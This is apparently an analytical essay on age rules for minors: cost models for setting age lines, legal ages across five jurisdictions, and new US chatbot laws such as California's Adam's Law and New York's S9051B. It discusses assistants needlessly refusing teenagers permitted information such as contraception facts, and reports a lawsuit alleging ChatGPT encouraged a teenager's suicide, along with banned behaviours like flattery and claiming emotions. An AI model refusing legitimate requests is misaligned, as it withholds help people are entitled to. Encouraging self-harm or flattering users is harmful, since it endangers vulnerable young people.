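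The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that all rules rest on generalizations that fail in some cases. A restaurant that bans dogs to prevent disturbances will turn away quiet dogs and admit noisy people. An age rule similarly restricts some mature teenagers and leaves some immature adults unrestricted. Finding a mature 16-year-old therefore doesn't show that a rule is bad. A critic has to show that a workable alternative would do better, or that the rule does more harm than having no rule.

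Franklin-Hall raises the harder objection that liberals wouldn't restrict anyone's basic liberties because of a weak correlation between maturity and race or sex, so they need a reason to accept one with age. The best answer is that an age rule burdens everyone for a while, but a rule based on race burdens the same people for life. This makes an imprecise age rule easier to accept when it does teenagers little harm. It doesn't help a 16-year-old who needs facts about contraception now and would have to wait two years for them.

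A set of age rules is most clearly flawed when it treats two subjects differently without a reason for the difference. Suppose an assistant will explain the risks of an acne drug to a 15-year-old but not those of the contraceptive pill. The two explanations are about equally hard to understand, and the facts about the pill are no more dangerous to know. The company might reply that contraception is a matter for parents. That is a reason, but the company must then apply it to other subjects that parents care about, such as religion. If it has no reason that it applies consistently, at least one of the rules is wrong, although the inconsistency doesn't show which.

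The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proposes a test for inconsistencies of this kind. If the law treats young people as competent enough for one right, it shouldn't deny them another that takes the same competence or less. For example, it wouldn't make sense to let them die in the army but not let them refuse medical treatment. The test works well here because both decisions can lead to death, but it needs to account for the stakes when they differ. Choosing a tattoo takes about as much understanding as choosing a haircut, but a tattoo is much harder to undo. The law can therefore set a later age for tattoos and still consistently let children choose their own haircuts.

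A company can also be arbitrary by using the same age for everything. Its rules on contraception, diets and roleplay exist for different reasons, and those reasons are unlikely to all stop applying at the same age. A company that uses a single age for convenience should admit that doing so is less accurate.

### Where should the line go?

A simple calculation shows how different ages can follow from the same principle. Let p be the chance that a person of a given age lacks the maturity a function requires. Let H be the harm of permitting the function to someone who lacks that maturity, and C the cost of restricting it for someone who has it. If the company permits the function to everyone of that age, the expected harm is pH per person. If it restricts the function, the expected cost is (1 − p)C. Restriction is the better choice when

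pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 0.6 at age 14, 0.4 at 16 and 0.2 at 18.

| How harm compares with cost | Restrict if p exceeds | Age 14 (p = 0.6) | Age 16 (p = 0.4) | Age 18 (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = C | 0.50 | Restrict | Permit | Permit |
| H = 3C | 0.25 | Restrict | Restrict | Permit |
| H = 9C | 0.10 | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |

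If p falls steadily by 0.1 a year, the line belongs at 15 when H = C, at 17½ when H = 3C and at 19 when H = 9C. The teenagers are equally mature in all three cases and only the stakes differ, so a company can set different ages for different functions without contradicting itself.

The calculation also shows why a line that is off by a few months is a minor problem, while one that is off by three years is a serious one. Near the best age, the expected losses from permitting and restricting are almost equal. When H = C, drawing the line at 15½ instead of 15 adds an average loss of 0.05C for each person between those ages. Drawing it at 18 adds an average of 0.3C per person and affects six times as many people, so the total added loss is 36 times as large.

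The formula doesn't determine how large H and C are. Franklin-Hall quotes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who thought it better for ten men to ruin themselves than for one to lose his liberty unjustly. This implies that C is at least ten times H, so a restriction would require p above 10/11, or about 0.91. By that standard, the company couldn't restrict even the 14-year-olds in the example. A company that treats a single teenager's injury as worse than thousands of needless refusals will restrict nearly everyone. Two companies could therefore agree about all the developmental evidence and still choose very different ages.

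Franklin-Hall argues that having to wait is a smaller loss for a teenager than for an adult who is already running her own life. If so, C, the loss to a mature person who is restricted, is lower for teenagers. Suppose p, the chance that a person is immature, is 0.2 for both a 17-year-old and a 25-year-old. Restriction is then better whenever C is less than a quarter of H, the harm to an immature person who is not restricted. If C is a fifth of H for the 17-year-old and half of H for the 25-year-old, the company should restrict only the 17-year-old, although both are equally likely to be immature. A line at the age of majority can therefore make sense even if maturity doesn't jump at that age. This reasoning works only for things that can wait, because otherwise C is no lower for the teenager.

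For real functions, p would also differ. UNICEF Innocenti distinguishes cognitive, physical, social, emotional and moral capacities, which develop at different rates, and reading about a drug requires a different mix of them than ending an intense roleplay does. Maturity may also depend on the rules themselves. The encyclopedia describes an argument that young people gain judgment partly by making their own choices. If that is right, needless restrictions also leave teenagers less prepared later, and C should include that loss.

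A company can also choose a milder response. A crisis line added to an answer takes a mature user a few seconds to read, so C and the threshold are both close to zero. Even a small chance that the user needs the number therefore justifies including it at any age. Refusing to answer has a much higher C, so it requires much stronger evidence of immaturity.

### Could an assistant judge maturity instead?

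Any age line is wrong for some people. An alternative is to let the assistant judge each user. The legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the two approaches in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as "under 18", fixes in advance what counts, while a standard, such as "mature enough", leaves more of that to whoever decides the case. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work each time someone has to follow or apply them, so rules tend to take less work overall for situations that come up often.

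Assistants answer the same kinds of questions millions of times, which favors rules. But software can also judge each conversation cheaply, which removes part of the advantage of rules. Case-by-case judgment is still harder on users, because a teenager can't easily predict whether the assistant will find her mature. Kaplow also pointed out that rules can be complex. A company could write a rule that depends on age, function and whether the user mentions friends who are filming.

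The encyclopedia describes four insurmountable problems with testing people individually before granting them rights: the scale of the task, the lack of an agreed procedure, possible bias against some groups, and corruption among those who run the tests. It also cites a reply that the state should bear the burden of testing because wrongly denying people their rights is so serious. This reply is weaker for AI assistants because a refusal from an assistant is usually less serious than a denial of rights, except when a teenager urgently needs the information.

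An assistant could handle the scale, but the other problems remain. Nobody has a reliable test of maturity that works from chat messages. A model might mistake a large vocabulary for good judgment and underrate a teenager who writes in a second language. The company would also have a conflict of interest if it earned more from users with fewer restrictions.

Such a test could become worse than a plain age line if teenagers learn to game it. Take 100 16-year-olds, of whom 60 are mature enough for some function and 40 aren't, and suppose H = 3C. An age rule that restricts them all wrongly restricts 60 people, for a total of 60C. A test that judges 80% of each group correctly would wrongly restrict 12 and wrongly permit 8, which lowers the total to 12C + 24C = 36C. But teenagers share tricks, and a second chatbot can write mature-sounding messages for them. If half of the 44 who fail learn to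 pass, the test wrongly restricts 6 people and wrongly permits 24, and the total rises to 78C. The test becomes worse than the age rule once about 29% of those who fail learn to pass, assuming that mature and immature users learn equally often.

These figures also leave out privacy. To judge how well a teenager controls herself when upset, the assistant would have to observe her in that state, probably more than once, and keep a record. A 16-year-old would then have to submit to psychological profiling to get an answer that any 18-year-old gets without it.

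An assistant can avoid much of this by assessing the request and what the user has said about her situation. Someone who wants a strict diet and says she fainted twice this week needs a different answer whether she is 16 or 36. She could leave out the fainting, so this approach will miss some people in danger, but it gives the company no reason to profile her character or collect more about her than she chose to write.

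Parents can often judge maturity better than software. Franklin-Hall notes that parents can adjust how they treat their own child, so they have less excuse than institutions for relying on age. A company could let a parent relax some defaults so that, for example, a 17-year-old wrestler can plan meals that a doctor has approved. This would help teenagers least when their parents are absent or hostile, so the defaults still have to be fair to a teenager whose parents never change them.

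## Why do legal ages differ by purpose and by country?

Parents can adjust a rule to one child, but lawmakers need ages that work for millions of people. They seldom use the same age for every purpose. In Alabama, a person can agree to most medical care at 16, sign a binding lease at 18, become a legal adult at 19 and buy beer at 21. The table compares five kinds of legal age in five places as of the end of 2025.

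| Place | Majority | Sexual consent | Digital consent | Medical treatment | Buying alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18 | 14; extra protection up to 18 against exploitation and abuse of authority | 16 | No fixed age; depends on the patient's understanding | 16 for beer and wine, 18 for spirits |
| England | 18 | 16; 18 if the other person is in a position of trust | 13 | 16; younger under the Gillick test | 18 |
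| Japan | 18, since April 2022 | 16, since July 2023; from 13 if the other person is less than five years older | No age in statute; official guidance suggests a parent's consent up to about 12 to 15 | No general age in statute | 20 |
| California | 18 | 18; a lesser offense if the two are within three years of age | 13, under federal law | 18; 12 for some services, such as treatment for infections | 21 |
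| Alabama | 19 | 16; an offense only if the older person is at least 16 and two years older | 13, under federal law | 16, since October 2025 | 21 |

Most of these ages are in general codes, such as Germany's Civil Code, Japan's Penal Code and California's Family Code. The digital ages come from data protection law: the EU's regulation in Germany, the Data Protection Act 2018 in England, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act in the two American states.

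The differences between countries are too large for development to explain. The age of consent is four years higher in California than in Germany, but Californians don't take four years longer to become capable of a sexual relationship. Lawmakers in the two places had different worries and different ideas about how much the criminal law should interfere in teenagers' lives.

### What each age is for

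The age of majority mainly determines who can make binding contracts and who is liable for debts. In many places a minor can cancel a contract, which protects teenagers from bad bargains but makes landlords and lenders reluctant to deal with them. Alabama sets a lower age for contracts than for majority. Under the state law in Justia's *Age of Majority Designated as 19 Years* (2024), an 18-year-old of sound mind is still a minor but can't use their age to get out of a contract.

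Laws on sexual consent exist to punish people who exploit the young. The Alabama statute in WomensLaw's *Rape in the second degree* (2025), for example, makes the older person guilty. These laws don't forbid a 15-year-old from learning about sex. England's Sexual Offences Act 2003 exempts people who advise a child in order to prevent pregnancy or infection, or to protect the child's safety or emotional well-being, so a nurse who explains contraception to a 15-year-old is not helping to commit an offense. English law does ban sexual communication with a child under 16, but only when an adult does it for sexual gratification.

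The digital age of consent determines whether a parent or the child makes decisions about the child's personal data. A 15-year-old in Germany who can't make those decisions alone may still read whatever the service publishes. According to the preamble to the EU regulation, a parent's consent shouldn't be necessary for preventive or counseling services offered directly to a child, evidently so that a privacy rule doesn't keep children from getting help.

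Ages for medical consent determine whose permission a doctor needs, and ages for buying alcohol determine whom shops must turn away. The American drinking age is 21 largely because a 1984 federal law, meant to reduce drunk driving, withheld highway money from states with a lower age. These laws don't determine whether a 17-year-old may ask how alcohol affects the liver.

So none of the ages in the table limits what a person may read or discuss. Separate laws restrict access to pornography and some films, usually until age 18. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to seek and receive information of all kinds, with no minimum age, although countries may restrict this right for reasons such as public health or morals. An age of consent of 16 is therefore not a good reason for a company to refuse to explain contraception to 15-year-olds, though the company may have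 other good reasons.

### Exceptions that a single number hides

Suppose a 17-year-old is in a sexual relationship with a 15-year-old who is two and a half years younger. If there is no pressure or exploitation, this is legal in Germany and under Japan's Penal Code, but it is a crime in England, California and Alabama. California usually treats it as a misdemeanor because the two are less than three years apart. Alabama treats it as a serious felony because they are more than two years apart. England has no close-in-age exception, but the Crown Prosecution Service's *Rape and Sexual Offences* lists a separate offense, with a lower maximum sentence, for defendants who are minors.

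Close-in-age rules target imbalances of power more precisely than a single age limit can. They also make the law harder to apply for anyone who knows only one person's age. If a 15-year-old mentions a partner, whether the relationship is legal may depend on the partner's date of birth.

A position of trust raises the age of consent. In England, a 17-year-old can consent to sex with a 30-year-old neighbor but not with a 30-year-old teacher at their school. The teacher's authority makes it harder for the student to refuse and easier for the teacher to build up to a sexual relationship over years. The law originally covered mainly roles in schools, hospitals and care homes. England and Wales added faith leaders and sports coaches in 2022, according to Thirtyone:eight (2025), a British child-protection charity. An adult who reasonably believes that the young person is 18 or over isn't guilty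 of abuse of position of trust, unless the young person is under 13.

Alabama law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *School Employee Engaging in a Sex Act with a Student* (2026), goes further by barring school employees from having sex with students under 19, and with some vulnerable students under 22, even if the student consents. An 18-year-old student there can therefore legally have a sexual relationship with most adults, but not with a school employee.

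Emancipation is a court order that gives a minor most of an adult's legal powers. In Alabama these include suing, signing contracts and selling land, according to Justia's *Entry of judgment relieving minor from disabilities of nonage* (2013). But Alabama's courts could emancipate only minors over 18, according to Justia's *When authorized; procedure generally* (2014), so they gained these powers at most a year early. California's courts can emancipate a 14-year-old who lives apart from their parents with the parents' consent and manages their own money. An emancipated teenager still can't buy alcohol until 21.

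The most complicated exceptions concern health care. The Alabama Legislature's *SB101* (2025) raised the general age of medical consent from 14 to 16. Minors of any age can still consent if they are pregnant, have graduated from high school, or support themselves and live apart from their parents. Any minor can also consent to care for pregnancy, a sexually transmitted infection or drug dependency. A 15-year-old in Alabama therefore usually needs a parent's permission to get a tooth filled, but not to get a pregnancy test.

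Consenting to care and refusing it are also separate powers in Alabama. A 17-year-old can start therapy without a parent's permission, but if they refuse mental health treatment, a parent can authorize it anyway if a mental health professional agrees that it is necessary. Providers also generally can't deny parents access to a minor's health information, even if the minor alone consented to the care, though there are exceptions for cases such as suspected abuse. "The age of medical consent is 16" is a correct summary, but it would badly mislead a 17-year-old who wanted to know whether a parent could find out about the therapy.

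### Why images have a higher age

Many countries prohibit sexual images of anyone under 18 even though a 16-year-old, or in Germany a 14-year-old, can consent to sex. The higher age for images reflects an added risk as well as the teenager's maturity. Other people can copy and sell an image for decades, and the person in it can't effectively withdraw consent. The US Supreme Court made this point in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), describing such material as a permanent record of the child's participation. Two years later, Congress raised the federal threshold for these images from 16 to 18.

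The calculation in the discussion of fair age lines gives the same result. Wrongly permitting an image is very harmful, while a mature 16-year-old loses little by waiting two years. An age that is too low would also help exploiters, who could pressure a 16-year-old into posing and then point to the teenager's agreement. Investigators often can't identify the person in an image, so they can't check whether that person consented.

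International agreements have led more countries to use 18 as the age threshold in child pornography law. A 2000 protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child requires its parties to ban child pornography, and the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse defines a child as anyone under 18, whatever the local age of consent. England raised its threshold from 16 to 18 in 2004.

Some countries make narrow exceptions for couples. English law has an exception for images of a 16- or 17-year-old made within a marriage or an established partnership. German law has one for images that people aged 14 or over make by agreement and keep strictly private. Both exceptions depend on who sees the image, which fits the idea that circulation is the main danger.

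### How and why the ages change

In April 2022, Japan lowered the age of majority from 20 to 18, mainly to give young people more say over their own lives. It had already lowered the voting age to 18. But it kept the ages for drinking, smoking and betting on races at 20 because of concerns about health and gambling addiction.

As a side effect, the change took away 18- and 19-year-olds' right to cancel contracts they had signed without a parent's agreement, and campaigners warned that pornography producers would take advantage of this. In June 2022, the Japanese parliament responded by giving performers of every age the right to cancel contracts to appear in pornographic videos and to stop the sale of those videos, because lawmakers found that older performers needed the protection too.

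In July 2023, Japan raised its age of sexual consent from 13 to 16. The old age dated from 1907, and acquittals in several sexual assault cases in 2019 had led to protests. Under the new rule, sex with someone aged 13 to 15 is a crime if the other person is at least five years older. Japan now lets 18-year-olds make more decisions than before and gives 14-year-olds more protection from adults. These changes are consistent because the two reforms deal with different dangers.

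The European Commission first proposed a digital age of 13 for every country, but a political compromise left the ages to vary. Sweden chose 13, Austria 14, France 15 and Germany 16, though nothing suggests that Swedish children understand privacy notices at a younger age than German children do. Denmark raised its age from 13 to 15 in 2024, and in 2025 the Spanish government sent parliament a bill to raise Spain's from 14 to 16.

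Minimum ages for social media are newer and higher. Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required the largest platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum of 16 across the EU, with access from 13 if parents agree. France's National Assembly voted for a minimum of 15 in January 2026. Even the Australian rule restricts only accounts, so a 14-year-old can still watch public videos without logging in. Lawmakers have begun to regulate chatbots separately.

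In Britain, by contrast, a bill before Parliament would lower the voting age to 16 for all UK elections, as it already is for Scottish and Welsh ones. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026) argues that giving young people a vote is fair, because government decisions will affect them for their whole lives, and that voting early builds a lasting habit. It doesn't mention research on reasoning, although the finding that reasoning in calm conditions levels off at about 16 would have supported its case.

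The bill also sets other ages. People could register at 14 so that they are ready to vote at 16, but they could not donate to parties until 16. The donation limit is unrelated to younger teenagers' judgment. The government plans to keep the data of 14- and 15-year-olds on the register private, so parties could not verify them as donors.

The House of Commons held its final vote on the bill on September 2, 2026, according to Ayes and Noes' *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). The House of Lords was still examining it in committee on November 24, according to BOVF's *Overseas voting debated in the House of Lords* (2026). UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) includes an amendment that would keep the voting age at 18 to match the minimum age for becoming a member of the Commons. Another amendment would replace 16 with 17, and its sponsors proposed it to make the government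 explain why it chose 16. The government's published reasons would support 15 or 17 almost as well.

Alabama also raised its age of medical consent for reasons other than new evidence about teenagers. The state had let 14-year-olds consent since 1972, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *House passes Senate bill raising age of medical consent for minors* (2025). The new law describes decisions about a child's health care as a parent's fundamental right. The state's medical licensing board adds in *Medical Age of Consent in Alabama Raised Effective Oct. 1* (ALBME, 2025) that the change brings Alabama into line with neighboring states. Weithorn and Campbell's evidence that 14-year-olds are competent to make such decisions doesn't refute the argument for parental rights, because a legislature can believe that parents should decide even when their child is competent.

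### Developmental science in court

Courts have made more use of the research, above all in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), in which the US Supreme Court abolished the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. Steinberg and Scott had argued in *Less Guilty by Reason of Adolescence* that the law already blames offenders less when their judgment is impaired, when they are coerced, or when the act is out of character. They thought adolescence resembles all three, because teenagers make worse decisions, are less able to resist pressure and don't yet have a settled character. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion relied on three very similar differences between juveniles and adults.

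In *Brains on Trial*, Steinberg considers the case important because of how this science informed the majority's thinking. But the Court also considered that thirty states had already rejected the death penalty for juveniles, and Kennedy presented the studies as tending to confirm what "any parent knows". He also acknowledged that the differences between juveniles and adults don't disappear when someone turns 18. The research supported a more lenient rule for teenagers, but the Court chose 18 because society already used that age for many other purposes.

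The American Psychological Association had supported Simmons, and Justice Antonin Scalia accused it in his dissent of having argued the opposite in *Hodgson v. Minnesota* (1990), a case about telling parents before a minor's abortion. In that case, the association had cited research showing that adolescents of 14 or 15 reason much as adults do. Scalia asked, in effect, how adolescents could be mature enough to decide about an abortion but too immature to be fully responsible for murder.

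Steinberg and colleagues replied in 2009 that the two situations require different abilities. A teenager considering an abortion usually has some time and can talk to a doctor or another adult, so the decision depends mostly on cognitive capacity. Teenagers often commit crimes on impulse and with friends, when psychosocial maturity matters more. The researchers' own tests, which the eleven-country survey later repeated, supported this distinction.

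The reply shows that the two positions need not contradict each other, but it fits the actual cases imperfectly. In its data, reasoning reaches adult levels at 16, a year or two later than the association had claimed in the abortion case. A pregnant teenager may also be frightened, short of time and under pressure from a partner or a parent. And Christopher Simmons, who was 17, hardly acted on impulse. He had planned the murder in advance, and he was the one putting pressure on his two younger friends, telling them that they could get away with it because they were minors.

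The association's two positions are also compatible because they apply different standards. A person can be competent enough to make a medical decision even if they do a little worse than the average adult. An offender needs only to be somewhat less blameworthy than an adult to escape the harshest punishment. The same 16-year-old can meet both standards, much as someone with a mild mental illness can consent to surgery and still receive a shorter sentence.

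The Supreme Court later banned life without parole for juveniles who hadn't killed anyone, and in 2012 it banned mandatory life without parole even for those who had. Judges could still impose that sentence case by case, and Steinberg told Medical Xpress (2012) that the ruling "might have gone further". In *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), the Court held that a judge doesn't have to find a juvenile incapable of reform before imposing the sentence. Some state courts have gone further than the Supreme Court. Once a court accepts that immaturity reduces blame, it has little reason, based on the evidence, to stop at 18. In January 2024, the highest court in Massachusetts relied partly on brain research to ban life without parole for people who were 18, 19 or 20 at the time of the crime.

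Legislatures have sometimes moved the other way. In October 2019, a 13-year-old boy in the Chinese city of Dalian killed a 10-year-old girl. In December 2020, China lowered the age of criminal responsibility from 14 to 12 for murder and for assaults that cause death (Shang, Fu and colleagues, 2022, *Psychometric Challenges in the Measurement of Constructs Underlying Criminal Responsibility*). Ireland's general minimum is 12, but it allows prosecutions for murder from 10. A 10-year-old doesn't have more self-control when the crime is worse, so the better defense of such rules is that even young children understand that killing is wrong. Public anger probably also helps explain them.

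Shang and colleagues surveyed about 3,200 Chinese students to test the assumption that responsibility grows with age. On a scale from 1 to 5, self-reported self-control averaged 3.86 at age 11, 3.25 at 15 and 3.48 at 19. By these scores, an 11-year-old would deserve more blame than a 19-year-old, though older students may judge themselves more harshly. Shang and colleagues still recommend raising the minimum age of criminal responsibility. They also recommend that courts examine whether each young defendant understood that the act was wrong.

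In Latin America, the minimum age of criminal responsibility in 2020 ranged from 12 in Brazil, Costa Rica and Ecuador to 16 in Argentina. Mercurio, García-López and colleagues (2020), in *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context*, reviewed the brain research and concluded that it can't identify the right age for any legal purpose. They still recommended raising the minimum instead of lowering it. That recommendation also depends on the judgment that punishing an immature child is worse than failing to punish a mature one, which brain scans can't establish.

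## What do the new chatbot laws require for minors?

None of those legal ages determines how a chatbot may talk to a 15-year-old. American states began to regulate this in 2025, and by July 2026 twelve had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. California and New York have gone furthest. Both treat users under 18 as minors, but most of their rules for minors haven't taken effect yet.

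| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Since January 1, 2026; its rules for known minors end on January 1, 2027 |
| California Digital Age Assurance Act | Passed | Starts in 2027 |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Passed | Starts on January 1, 2027, with most duties from July 1; first audits due by January 1, 2029 |
| New York AI companion law | In force | Since November 5, 2025 |
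| New York S9051B | Passed | Starts on January 1, 2027 |

### California's first law and a veto

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots. It defines these as chatbots that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also fit this definition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1119* (2026).

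Under SB 243, every operator, meaning a company that makes such a chatbot available, must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users at risk to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. An operator that never learns a user's age does not have these additional duties toward that user, so the law gives it little reason to find out.

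A second bill, AB 1064, would have gone much further by prohibiting companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Newsom vetoed it because it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. His worry was reasonable, because a determined user can push almost any general model into saying something harmful, and a company can't easily prove that its model is incapable of it.

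Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. Child-safety groups objected both to the measure's content and to a company helping to write its own rules. The two organizations put the measure on hold, and legislators used its framework for a new bill.

### Adam's Law

Newsom signed that bill, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. His parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him.

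Adam's Law requires a company to either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children, so a company can't avoid providing those protections by not knowing which users are minors. Under the second option, adults also get the children's time limits until the company has actual knowledge that they are adults. A company that excludes minors avoids most of the law's requirements, but it must still check ages and publish a description of how it does so.

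Under the Digital Age Assurance Act, which California passed in 2025, operating systems must ask for the user's age at account setup and send apps one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. This signal doesn't identify the user. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a developer that receives the signal is treated as knowing the user's age range. When someone uses a browser and no signal is available, the company must instead meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The draft regulations under that law allow methods such as facial age estimation and identity documents, but not a user's own statement of age.

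The signal would let a company treat a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, but Adam's Law defines a child as anyone under 18 and makes few distinctions by age below that. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), has two exceptions: parents must be able to block a chatbot completely for a child under 16, and the limits on chatbot memory are somewhat looser from age 16. A June draft would have required companies to assess how risks differ by age group and developmental stage. The final law has no such requirement, so a company can comply without considering the evidence for treating younger and older teenagers differently.

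From July 1, 2027, a company that admits minors must start them with these default settings:

- no use of earlier conversations in later ones, with the looser rule from age 16;
- no push notifications;
- at most one hour in a continuous session;
- at most two hours a day across all the company's companion chatbots.

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. A 17-year-old whose parents never link an account is therefore limited to two hours a day, even when studying for an exam. None of the studies of teenagers and chatbots described earlier tested a two-hour limit.

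The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest, claiming emotions, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks, or flattering the child out of proportion to the context. OpenAI's teen rules already cover several of these. The law expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, so a company can't cite the law as a reason to avoid those subjects.

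If the company determines that a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, it must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. It may notify the parent only if this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and it must tell the child about the notice. The company can choose the crisis line instead, although the sponsors' press release, the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, describes the law as requiring notice to a parent in such cases.

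The June draft would have required notice within 12 hours of any substantial risk of a covered harm, including financial harm. The narrower trigger fits the evidence that broad notification rules stop teenagers from seeking help. However, companies must still warn children with linked accounts that a parent may hear about "potential risks to the child's safety or well-being." That wording covers far more than an imminent threat, so the warning could discourage some teenagers from confiding.

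Independent auditors must check each company's compliance by January 1, 2029, or before its chatbot's first public release, whichever is later, and every two years after that. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue over actual harm.

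The start dates seem to leave a gap. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, and nothing in the text delays that deletion beyond January 1, 2027, but the replacement rules start six months later. Read literally, the two laws together won't require break reminders or measures against sexual images for minors during the first half of 2027, although the suicide protocol will still apply to all users.

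### New York's twelve banned features

New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts (WSHU, 2025). On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law for minors, S9051B. The table compares the twelve features that S9051B lists as "unsafe" (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) with the closest rules in Adam's Law.

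| New York bans | Closest rule in Adam's Law |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | Similar |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure | Narrower: no romantic interest or claims of a special relationship |
| Personal opinions or emotional appeals | No rule on opinions; no encouraging emotional reliance |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Only excessive praise or flattery |
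| Unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions | None |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago | Memory off by default, with an exception for safety |
| Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature | Regular notices that it is an AI |
| Other deceptive or companion-like features that the attorney general identifies | None |
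| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | Similar, but covers only encouragement |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | Similar on secrecy and help |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails | No discouraging breaks or urging frequent returns |
| Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Similar, with different legal definitions |

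The law covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language. On a plain reading, this includes general assistants. It exempts customer-service and research tools only if they can't respond on other topics.

Under the ban, a company may offer these features only if the user isn't a "covered minor" and the company has used a permitted method to establish this. A covered minor is someone the company actually knows to be under 18, which sounds like SB 243's standard. But a company that never checks a user's age can't offer the features, even if it doesn't know the user is a minor. The law firm Fox Rothschild describes this as shifting the burden toward active age checks.

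Until the attorney general's rules take effect, a company may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one way to check age, including one that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must generally delete the information as soon as the check is over. An adults-only rule in a company's terms of service, such as Anthropic's, wouldn't be enough by itself.

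The law applies to users only while they are in New York, wherever they live. A teenager from Albany who opens the app on a trip to Vermont loses its protection.

The New York bill sets January 1, 2027 as the date the law takes effect, and Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) and Yanes's *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (2026) give the same date. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave June 1, 2027, but companies should plan for the date in the bill. Only another law could change that date, which is possible because New York governors sometimes sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it later.

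### Colorado and other countries

Colorado also passed a chatbot law in 2026. It requires companies to estimate users' ages for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong. Based on draft regulations that Colorado's attorney general released in August, they expect largely the same methods to meet both Colorado's and California's requirements.

The European Union's AI Act sets no minimum age for using chatbots. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm. The European Parliament has called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, but the call is non-binding. Britain's Online Safety Act requires services that publish pornography, including AI-generated pornography, to keep out under-18s. In February 2026, the British government announced plans to apply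 the Act's rules on illegal content to all chatbots.

Since March 2026, Australian industry codes have required companies to prevent chatbots from giving under-18s sexual material or encouraging them to harm themselves. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed requiring companies to get a guardian's consent before offering minors emotional companionship from an AI.

### Where the laws conflict

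A company can comply with each state's law by changing the chatbot's behavior based on the user's location. If it wants a single version for everyone, it will run into conflicts between the laws. Some conflicts also exist within one state's law.

New York and California limit chatbots' memory differently. If a 14-year-old mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks about a candy bar on Tuesday, New York's rule may prevent the chatbot from using Monday's information to warn her. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this example to the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection. California's default limit exempts information necessary for a child's safety, so the chatbot could give the warning there. Following New York's rule everywhere would satisfy both laws but make the assistant less safe for this child, unless it asked about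 allergies again.

The laws also differ in how sure a company must be of someone's age. Suppose a 16-year-old enters a false birth date when setting up a phone, which then sends apps the signal for "18 and over." In California, the signal is the primary evidence of age, so a chatbot app may treat the teenager as an adult. If the same teenager opens the chatbot in a browser that sends no signal, the draft regulations would require a stronger check. New York doesn't let companies rely on a user's own claim to be an adult. A birth date typed into a phone looks much like such a claim, so the company might have to ask for a face scan or another check there.

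The third conflict is within Adam's Law, between notifying parents and protecting privacy. If a company knows from a child's conversations that the child has seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent "if practicable," unless it has already done so. The exception for dangerous homes, which applies to notices about imminent threats, does not apply here. But the law also lists a "highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights" among the harms that companies must assess and reduce.

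A 17-year-old who lives alone with a violent father might tell the chatbot that she has cut herself because of him. If the company can reach him, it seems to have a duty to notify him, even though this could expose her to more violence. The company might argue that a dangerous notice isn't practicable, but a court could disagree. The company must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, and it can't delete her account during that time, even if she asks.

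### Do the laws violate free speech?

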